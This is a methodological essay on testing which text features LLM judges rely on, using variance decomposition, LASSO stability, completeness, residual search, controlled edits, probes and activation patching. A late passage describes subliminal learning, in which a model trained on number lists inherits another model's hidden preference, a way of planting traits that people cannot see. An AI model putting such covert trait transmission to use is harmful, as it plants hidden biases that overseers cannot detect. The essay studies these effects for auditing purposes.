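A model's real preference for length can also be mistaken for attention to quality. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated data, concerns ratings of how appropriate language learners' requests are. Appropriate requests tend to be longer, because the phrases that soften a request add words. Length correlated at 0.38 with the simulated human scores and at 0.56 with the simulated language models' scores. For each extra standard deviation of length, about ten words, the language models'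 scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human ones. Only this extra rise is evidence of a preference for length, which the tutorial had built into the data. None of its earlier checks of reliability and agreement had detected the preference.

### Unique and shared variance

An analyst who has thought of both features can ask what each one adds to the other. Write R²(A) and R²(B) for the out-of-sample R² with one feature, or one group of features, and R²(A+B) for the figure with both. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), which predicts brain activity from two different descriptions of language, divides the explained variance like this:

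unique to A = R²(A+B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A+B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A+B)

For the judge that responds only to length, detail correctly gets a unique share of 0. But we can't tell from the formulas which feature the shared part belongs to, and two very different judges can produce the same division. In this table, length and detail again have a correlation of 0.8.

| What the judge responds to | Length alone | Detail alone | Both | Unique to length | Unique to detail | Shared |
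|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Length and detail equally, with 11% noise | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| A third quality that accounts for the correlation between length and detail | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

The judge in the middle row relies on both listed features, and the one in the bottom row relies on neither. Dividing up the variance would not distinguish them, but collecting the judgments twice would, because only one of the judges is noisy. The middle row also shows how small a feature's unique share can be even when the judge gives both features equal weight.

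Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) provide a real example in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They simulated a social network in which five language models ran the accounts. Each account had a persona copied from an AI agent on the social network Moltbook. They predicted how many comments an account's posts attracted. The number of comments measures engagement rather than a rating, and it partly reflects visibility because the simulated feed promotes posts that already have comments. Still, every comment came from a language model that had chosen what to reply to.

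| Features | Out-of-sample R² alone | Unique R² |
|---|---|---|
| Post length | 0.175 | 0.051 |
| Writing style | 0.192 | 0.016 |
| Which language model wrote the posts | 0.096 | 0.001 |
| Persona | 0.057 | 0.008 |
| All four together | 0.259 | |

The unique shares add up to only 0.076, so about 70% of what the full formula explains is shared between groups of features. Someone who read only the last column would conclude that the choice of language model made no difference.

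The choice of language model clearly affected how many comments a post received. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the models among the personas, and the same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post with gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 with Magistral-Small. The simulator never showed the other agents which model had written a post, so a model could attract comments only through what it wrote, and the formula already included measures of length and style. The 0.001 means that knowing the author hardly improves a prediction that already uses these measures, but replacing the author could still change engagement.

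### Why LASSO selections change between samples

The LASSO makes shared variance harder to see because it often gives all the weight to one of several correlated features. Suppose a judge gives equal weight to two features that have a correlation of 0.95. The best formula using only one of them explains 97.5% of the variance that both explain together. The penalty is the same whether the formula splits a given weight between the two features or assigns it all to one. Small chance patterns in the sample then determine which feature stays.

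Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted house values from 150 variables. They divided their data into ten parts of about 5,000 homes and fitted a LASSO to each part. Every formula left out more than half of the variables, and few variables were consistently included or excluded, but the R² stayed roughly constant. Very different formulas can make similar predictions because many of the variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, can substitute for one another. Hebiri and Lederer (2012), in *How Correlations Influence Lasso Prediction*, similarly argue that the LASSO can predict well at any degree of correlation between variables with a suitable penalty, even though correlation makes it hard to select the right variables.

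The main LASSO formula in the house study gave no weight to the number of dining rooms, but it may have captured their effect through other variables. Similarly, if a formula fitted to a hiring tool's judgments includes an applicant's home town and previous employers, a zero weight on the applicant's school would be weak evidence that the tool ignores schools.

One common response is *stability selection*, in which the analyst refits the LASSO on many random subsamples and counts how often it selects each feature. This can rank a less important feature above more important ones. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) studied a case with two highly correlated, equally important features and a third, less important one. In large samples, the LASSO selects each of the correlated features about half the time and the less important feature almost always. They call this "vote-splitting".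 An analyst can guard against it by counting how often the LASSO selects at least one of a group of correlated features.

*A Stable Lasso* (2025) and *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) propose changes to the LASSO that make its selections more consistent. But a consistent selection can still be wrong. Suppose a judge uses only length, which is correlated with detail. If the list of candidate features includes detail but not length, the LASSO will select detail in every sample.

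### Rare features that decide cases

A feature can also decide individual cases while barely affecting R². If a feature is present in a proportion p of the items, changes the judgment by d and is unrelated to everything else, it contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance.

Suppose a hiring tool rejects everyone whose cover letter mentions a trade union, whatever else the letter says, and accepts half of other applicants. If 1% of letters mention a union, this rule contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025 to the variance of the tool's decisions, which is about 0.25, so it accounts for 1% of the variance. If the tool accepts only a tenth of other applicants, the share falls to 0.1%, because it would have rejected most of those who mention a union anyway. A formula that omits union mentions could still have an R² of 0.95 or more against the tool's underlying probabilities.

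In the running example, a phrase that appears in 1% of the arguments and lowers each of their scores by two points would account for 1% of the variance, far below the margin of error of about 0.05 for R². Reading the residuals might not reveal the effect either, since the linear model's typical error is already 1.7 points.

Even if the phrase is on the list, the LASSO may drop it. If every feature is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a phrase that adds 2 points and appears in 1% of arguments has a weight of 2 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.199. A feature that adds half a point and appears in half the arguments has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With λ/n = 0.2 and uncorrelated features, the LASSO keeps the common feature and sets the phrase's weight to zero, although the phrase has four times the effect where it occurs. If the phrase appears in one argument in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 arguments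 has a 37% chance of not containing it.

### When the items change

A proxy predicts well only while its correlation with the feature the model uses holds. In the length and detail example, the fitted formula predicts a score 0.8 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of detail. If people started using chatbots to pad out thin arguments, length and detail would become less correlated. If both still varied as much as before and their averages stayed the same, the formula's R² would be 1.6r − 0.64, where r is the new correlation.

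| Correlation of detail and length in the new arguments | R² of the old formula |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.64 |

The judge applies the same rule throughout, but the formula is useless once the correlation falls by only half. Ordinary cross-validation on the original collection would not reveal this problem, because every fold contains the same correlation.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) found a similar failure with a different kind of imitation. They trained small language models to match brackets, then compressed part of each model's internal calculations. On bracket patterns from the training data, the compressed versions made nearly the same predictions as the originals. On new patterns, the originals still performed almost perfectly, but the compressed versions often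 gave different answers.

These were simplified copies of a network's internals, not linear models of content features, so the comparison with judging is loose. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps when they trained models on Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The gaps were smaller when many local cues contributed to a prediction, and grading an essay may be more like those cases than like matching brackets.

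*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used the internal activity of a Llama model acting as a judge to predict when it would judge unfairly. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.90 and a linear method had 0.87. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the trees fell to 0.75, while the linear method fell only to 0.82. This reversal is a reason to test any flexible model of a judge on a new benchmark before relying on it.

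### Forecasting with a proxy

Someone who only wants a forecast may not need to know which features the model uses. If a debate site wants to know how many of next month's arguments will score above 7, a formula based on detail is enough, as long as next month's arguments resemble last month's. Mullainathan and Spiess recommend machine learning for problems like this, where the goal is prediction and nobody needs to interpret the weights. Hoffman's paramorphic models are useful in the same way.

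*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) makes a stronger case that a pattern inside a model can predict its behaviour without causing it. It trained 270 models to classify strings of brackets and found that patterns in their internal activity on familiar strings predicted which rule they would follow on unfamiliar ones. The patterns were predictive even when the models did not depend on them to carry out the rule, and some components associated with a rule worked against it. But learning which pattern goes with which rule requires many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings is already known, and an analyst with one judge and one collection of arguments has no comparable set.

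If the scores have a variance of 4, a linear model with an R² of 0.64 still has a typical error of 1.2 points on a single argument. These errors partly cancel out in a monthly total, but not for a writer whose argument just misses the threshold.

The forecast also fails if people act on it. If the site tells writers that detail earns higher scores, some will add detail and cut words elsewhere to keep the same length. The formula predicts that their scores will rise, but they won't. An auditor who tries to correct the judge by telling it to ignore detail would also fail.

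*Position* (2026), an argument for studying how AI models develop during training, recommends testing explanations on inputs where the supposed mechanism remains but rival shortcuts no longer work. For this judge, the analyst could collect short, detailed arguments and long, vague ones. The formula would rank the short ones higher, and the judge would do the opposite.

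## How to test for reliance on non-obvious features

In the running example, noise and the listed features leave 24% of the variance unexplained. Four tests can narrow down what produces it. The analyst predicts the judgments from the whole text, searches the residuals for a pattern that readers would miss, edits that pattern to see whether the judgments change, and finally examines the language model's internal states.

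### Predicting the judgments from the whole text

Twenty ratings leave out most of what an argument contains. To see how much the omitted content affects the judge's scores, the analyst trains a predictor on the text itself. The analyst can regress the scores on an embedding of each argument, or fine-tune a small language model (continue its training) to predict them. Nobody has to understand how this predictor works, because it only serves as a benchmark.

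Say it reaches an out-of-sample R² of 0.50. Economists call the comparison between a simple model and such a benchmark *completeness*. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives the formula as

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

Guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 4, the LASSO gives 2.8, and the whole-text predictor gives 2.0. The LASSO's completeness is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(4 − 2.0) = 0.60, which means that using the named features reduces the error by 60% as much as using the whole text.

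The measure comes from *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019). The paper found that Cumulative Prospect Theory, a formula for how people value gambles, was 95% complete although its mean squared error was 67.38. Among the models it used of how people perceive randomness, the best was only 24% complete. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) explains that the error alone is uninformative because it combines the room for a better model with noise that no model using the same features could remove.

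Completeness depends on the benchmark's inputs. If the benchmark is the boosted trees, which use the same 20 ratings as the LASSO, completeness is 0.30/0.36 = 0.83. A better formula for those ratings would then add little, so the analyst has more to gain from better ratings or new features.

Fudenberg and colleagues could estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts the average outcome for each exact combination of features. That method doesn't work here because no two arguments share the same text, so the analyst has to use a trained predictor. With only 1,000 arguments to learn from, it will probably do worse than the best possible predictor. If a perfect predictor would reach 0.60, the limit set by the noise, the true completeness is 0.50.

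*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) criticises the usual measure for scoring only the best-fitting version of a theory. An analyst who predicted in advance that evidence would get the largest weight therefore scores no better than one who let the LASSO choose. The paper proposes a second measure that also penalises a theory for the poor predictions it would have allowed.

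Some researchers treat people's consistency with their own earlier answers as the best accuracy a model could reach. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes AI simulations of individual people that reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves two weeks later. That ratio includes the accuracy that guessing would achieve. If people repeat 80% of their answers and guessing gets 50% right, a simulation that is 85% as accurate as people gets 68% right, which closes only 60% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

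In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, the sparse autoencoder's features were only 35% to 48% complete relative to those from the trained network, as measured by AUC. Leakage may make that share look too low.

### The full account of the running example

The analyst can now divide up all of the variance.

| Part of the variance | Share | How the analyst estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.40 | Judge every argument twice |
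| Linear effects of the listed features | 0.30 | LASSO |
| Non-linear effects of the listed features | 0.06 | Boosted trees minus LASSO |
| Predictable from the text beyond the listed features | 0.14 | Whole-text predictor minus boosted trees |
| Stable but unpredicted | 0.10 | Reliability minus whole-text predictor |

The 0.14 is the best place to look for non-obvious features, but it may contain none. The whole-text predictor can pick up features the analyst left out, such as humour, but also obvious features the analyst listed but measured badly. For the earlier noiseless judge that responds only to evidence, the faulty ratings gave an R² of 0.7. A good predictor trained on the text doesn't depend on those ratings, so its R² could approach 1, and the gap of 0.3 would be due entirely to evidence.

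The 0.10 is even harder to interpret. More training data might make some of it predictable. Some may come from rounding the scores, and some from properties that embeddings represent poorly, such as whether a calculation is correct.

Subtracting 0.36 from 0.50 also assumes that the whole-text predictor has captured everything the ratings contain. It may not have, so the analyst should fit another predictor that receives both the text and the ratings. If that predictor reaches 0.53, the share beyond the listed features is 0.53 − 0.36 = 0.17.

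### Residuals that several judges share

Before searching the residuals, the analyst can have a second language model judge the same arguments, fit a linear model to its scores and correlate the two sets of residuals. The judges' run-to-run errors are independent, so they can't produce a correlation. In the running example, the residuals have a variance of 2.8, of which 1.2 is stable. If the second judge's residuals have the same total and stable variance, and the judges share all of the stable part, the correlation is 1.2/2.8 = 0.43. A correlation of 0.30 would mean that they share 70% of the stable part.

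Shared residuals are good evidence against noise, but they don't identify the cause. Both linear models use the same ratings, so if the rater overlooked a well-chosen example in argument C, both judges will score C higher than predicted. Leaving an obvious feature out of both models has the same effect.

They also don't show that the judges are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five language models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between two raters' scores:

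| What they rated | Two language models | Two people | A language model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality, which has checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the language models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Averaging more language models brought the scores closer to what the models had in common, not to the human ratings. These correlations are between whole scores, not residuals, but the same caution applies. To find out whether a shared residual reflects knowledge, the analyst needs the right answers and the lens model's C term.

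### Searching the residuals

The simplest way to look for non-obvious features is to read the arguments with the largest positive and negative residuals side by side. Pairing arguments with similar ratings on the listed features, such as evidence and clarity, makes other differences easier to see. The discovery algorithms described earlier can run the same search on many more arguments, using the residuals in place of the judgments.

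Word frequencies are another option, as in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, which uses them to predict where language models judge badly.

Any long search will find patterns that are due to chance. An analyst who tests 200 useless features at the usual 5% level should expect about ten of them to look significant. So the analyst has to set some arguments aside before the search begins, then use them once to test the features the search found.

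### The mugshot study

Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of jailing decisions is the most complete example of such a search. The decisions came from human judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who jailed 23.3% of defendants before trial. The system was an image model, a neural network that received only the pixels of a mug shot and predicted whether the judge had jailed the person. The procedure went as follows:

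1. *Train a predictor.* They trained the network on 22,696 cases and tested it on 9,604 others. From the mug shot alone it reached an AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.780 when they added the charge, criminal record, age and gender. The quarter of defendants with the highest predictions were 20.4 percentage points more likely to be jailed than the quarter with the lowest.
2. *Compare it with known features.* These explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the rest could have been prediction error with no relation to real decisions. They therefore turned to the decisions themselves, where the network's predictions explained 3.3% of the variance and the known features together 1.6%.
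3. *Ask people to guess.* Participants saw pairs of mug shots matched on gender, race and age, and earned five cents for each correct guess about whom the judge had jailed. After practice with feedback, they were right 51.4% of the time. Controlling for these guesses and all the known features lowered the weight on the network's prediction only from 0.70 to 0.62.
4. *Alter the faces.* A second network, trained to generate realistic mug shots, produced pairs of faces that were as similar as possible except in the predicted chance of detention. One pair ranged from 13% to 41%.
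5. *Have outsiders name the difference.* Fifty-four participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher prediction. They began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% then described the difference as one of grooming.
6. *Measure the new feature.* Another 343 people, who had not seen the altered pairs, rated real mug shots for grooming. The ratings were correlated with the network's predictions.
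7. *Repeat.* They trained a new predictor on jailed and released defendants who were equally well groomed, and generated new pairs. This time about 22% of the comments described how heavy or full the face was.

Outsiders did the naming because researchers can see whatever they like in ambiguous images. Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside another 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the article, and the main findings also held in those cases.

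Judges jailed defendants less often if they were well-groomed or heavy-faced. The gap in jailing rates between the top and bottom quarters was 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heaviness. Both gaps were larger than the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

Even so, the two discoveries raised the explained share of the variation in the network's predictions only from 22% to 27%. Part of the reason may be measurement error, because two people's grooming ratings of the same face had a correlation of 0.14. Averaging about 11 ratings per face raises the reliability to roughly 0.64. But most of the variation remained unexplained after a successful search, so finding one non-obvious feature is little evidence about what explains the rest.

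Ludwig and Mullainathan then checked whether insiders already knew about these features. They asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges' decisions depend on, and nobody mentioned appearance apart from race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like heaviness. The staff's guesses about real decisions were about as accurate as the network's predictions, with an R² of 0.0165 compared with 0.0166. Combining the two gave an R² of 0.0338, nearly the sum, so the staff and the network used different information.

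### Asking readers what they notice and expect

An analyst can use the same guessing step with text. Readers see pairs of arguments, guess which one the language model scored higher, and are rewarded for correct guesses. The analyst averages several readers' guesses and adds them to the 20 ratings as another feature. The guesses capture anything readers recognise as relevant, even if they can't put it into words. If R² rises from 0.36 to nearly 0.50, obvious features explain most of the 0.14 difference. If R² hardly rises and the guesses aren't too noisy, the argument for non-obvious features is much stronger.

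Once the search has produced a candidate feature, the analyst can test separately whether readers notice it and whether they expect it to affect the score. Suppose the language model gives higher scores to arguments with more commas per sentence. The feature is non-obvious if readers can't tell which of two arguments has more commas per sentence, or if they can tell but don't predict that this raises the score.

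Some properties are easy to measure but go unnoticed. *Represented but misread* uses a public collection of real and fake hotel reviews. Human readers tell the two apart barely better than chance, but classifiers based on word frequencies separate them well.

People can also expect a feature to matter when it doesn't. In the same study, students listed features that made chat messages sound AI-written, such as dashes and perfect capitalisation. AI models then revised their own messages to remove these features, but this hardly changed language models' judgments of who had written the messages.

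### Editing one feature at a time

So far the comma rate only predicts the scores. Ludwig and Mullainathan couldn't repeat real hearings with the defendants' faces altered, so they showed participants randomly altered mug shots and asked them to act as the judge. The participants were more likely to jail defendants whose faces were less well groomed or less heavy, which suggests but doesn't prove that real judges respond in the same way. An analyst can test a language model directly by changing the text and asking for a new judgment.

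Suppose the analyst removes commas from all 1,000 arguments and has the language model score both versions. Each score has a noise variance of 1.6, so the difference between two scores has a noise variance of 3.2, and the average difference has a standard error of about √(3.2/1,000) = 0.06 points. Because the design compares each argument with itself, it could easily detect an average effect of 0.2 points.

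It is hard to change only one feature at a time. Removing commas usually means splitting sentences, which may make an argument easier to follow. A language model that does the rewriting may also correct the spelling. Even among Ludwig and Mullainathan's generated faces, some pairs meant to match on grooming still differed slightly in it.

Reber and colleagues dealt with this in the study of length and reward models described earlier. They had a language model rewrite each text twice, for example from long to short and then back to long, and compared the two rewritten versions with each other. Suppose a judge ignores length but dislikes spelling mistakes, and the rewriting always corrects them:

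| Version of the review | Spelling mistakes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, long | Yes | 5.0 |
| First rewrite, short | No | 5.8 |
| Second rewrite, long again | No | 5.8 |

Comparing the original with the short version suggests that shortening adds 0.8 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. The second comparison corrects only for side effects that both rewrites share. If shortening a text also removes its evidence, the second rewrite won't reliably restore it.

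The analyst therefore needs some controls:

- Score the unchanged text again, to measure noise.
- Score a paraphrase that keeps the comma rate the same, to measure the effect of rewriting.
- Have people who don't know the purpose rate both versions on the listed features and check that the claims are the same.
- Add commas to other arguments and see whether the effect reverses.

Counting the changed words can't replace the third control. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to 46 language models and 142 people. In one problem, soup is on the stove, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. Putting the soup on the table instead changes only one word but reverses the answer.

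Another of their edits leaves the right answer alone. If something is north of you, it is still north of you after you turn around, whether it is a painting or a city. But people answered problems of this kind correctly 58% of the time with nearby objects and 64% with distant ones like cities, and the language model that best matched them showed the same preference. The reasoning required is identical, so a difference like this is evidence of reliance on the content. (Using several objects of each kind guards against the quirks of a single word.)

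An edit can also show that the model relies on a non-obvious feature that explains little of the gap. For example, if one more comma per sentence raises the score by 0.3 points, and the comma rate has a standard deviation of 0.8 and is unrelated to everything else, commas contribute (0.3 × 0.8)² = 0.058 to a score variance of 4. That is 1.4% of the variance, or about a tenth of the 0.14 gap.

### Looking inside the model

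If the language model's weights are public, the analyst can record its internal activity as it processes an argument and train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from this activity. A successful probe shows that the model represents the property, but the model's judgment may not depend on that property.

*Represented but misread* tested six language models on whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Converted to AUC, the results look like this:

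| Texts | Word frequencies | Probes (median) | Answers of the models after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Newspaper segments | At least 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.24–0.52 |
| Textbook summaries | At least 0.99 | Above 0.99 | 0.36–0.68 |

The models contained nearly all the information they needed, but most of their answers were close to chance or worse. An AUC of 0.24 means the model tended to rate the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. An analyst who looked only at the probe results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how these models judge.

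The study then used *activation patching*, which copies internal states from one version of a model into another, to find where the information gets lost. On the textbook summaries, the original version of one model, Apertus, had an AUC of 0.62, and a version with further training had 0.49. The further-trained version's AUC was 0.47 when it was given the original's states for the words of the text, and 0.61 when it was given the original's states for the question and answer cue after the text. These patching results are from the middle of the network. In earlier layers, patching the states for the text also made some difference.

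*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* found a similar gap in two models that rated news summaries. In seven of eight comparisons, probes agreed with expert ratings better than the models' own scores did. On fluency, the models' scores agreed with the experts less than chance (−0.42 and −0.11, where 0 is chance), while the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60. The instructions may explain part of the fluency result, because they asked for no formatting errors although every summary was in lower case.

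The paper states that its evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the judges use these features when scoring. The features may also be mislabeled. For one of the models, published descriptions of the features that tracked summary quality referred to numbers and code, which an analyst could take for a strange hidden criterion.

To show that a model uses a feature, the analyst has to change the model's internal activity and see whether its judgment changes. Studdiford and Lupyan did this with two groups of neurons, one sensitive to the specific content of a problem and the other to its abstract structure. The models represented both content and structure, but disturbing the neurons showed that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for the human-like answers.

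Internal edits need controls too, because shifting a network's activations in any direction may change its output. *Represented but misread* compared the effect of its authorship direction with those of 100 control directions, half of them random and half taken from differences between random groups of texts.

### Demonstrated reliance on subtle cues

Language models can infer information that a text never states. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 read people's essays and gave one-word answers about each writer's gender, sexuality and other traits. Others found that GPT-4-class models could name certain well-known internet writers from a newly written comment. The 2024 experiment did not establish that GPT-3.5 was better at this than people, and it tested only what the model could infer when asked. A model that grades an essay might infer the writer's gender without that affecting the grade.

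*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that text can carry cues people can't see. A language model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second copy of the model, trained on those lists, came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not appear when the two models were built from different base models, so a signal that affects one judge may not affect another. But the experiment changed a model's preferences through training, and it doesn't show that a judge, once trained, uses such signals to score texts.

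The training experiment in *Represented but misread* is closer to judging. It added about 2,000 news articles, correctly labelled as human or AI, to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The model became better at recognising AI text in the local newspaper and the textbook summaries. It became worse than chance on the chat messages, because patterns that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in chats. Its answers there followed the predictions of a probe trained on news. For comparison, the study trained other copies with random labels or with an unrelated question about the same articles. The model had learned from a small set of labels to rely on a pattern that nobody had described to it.

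However, that pattern may be obvious. In a separate experiment, people told the human and AI chat messages apart with an AUC of 0.82.
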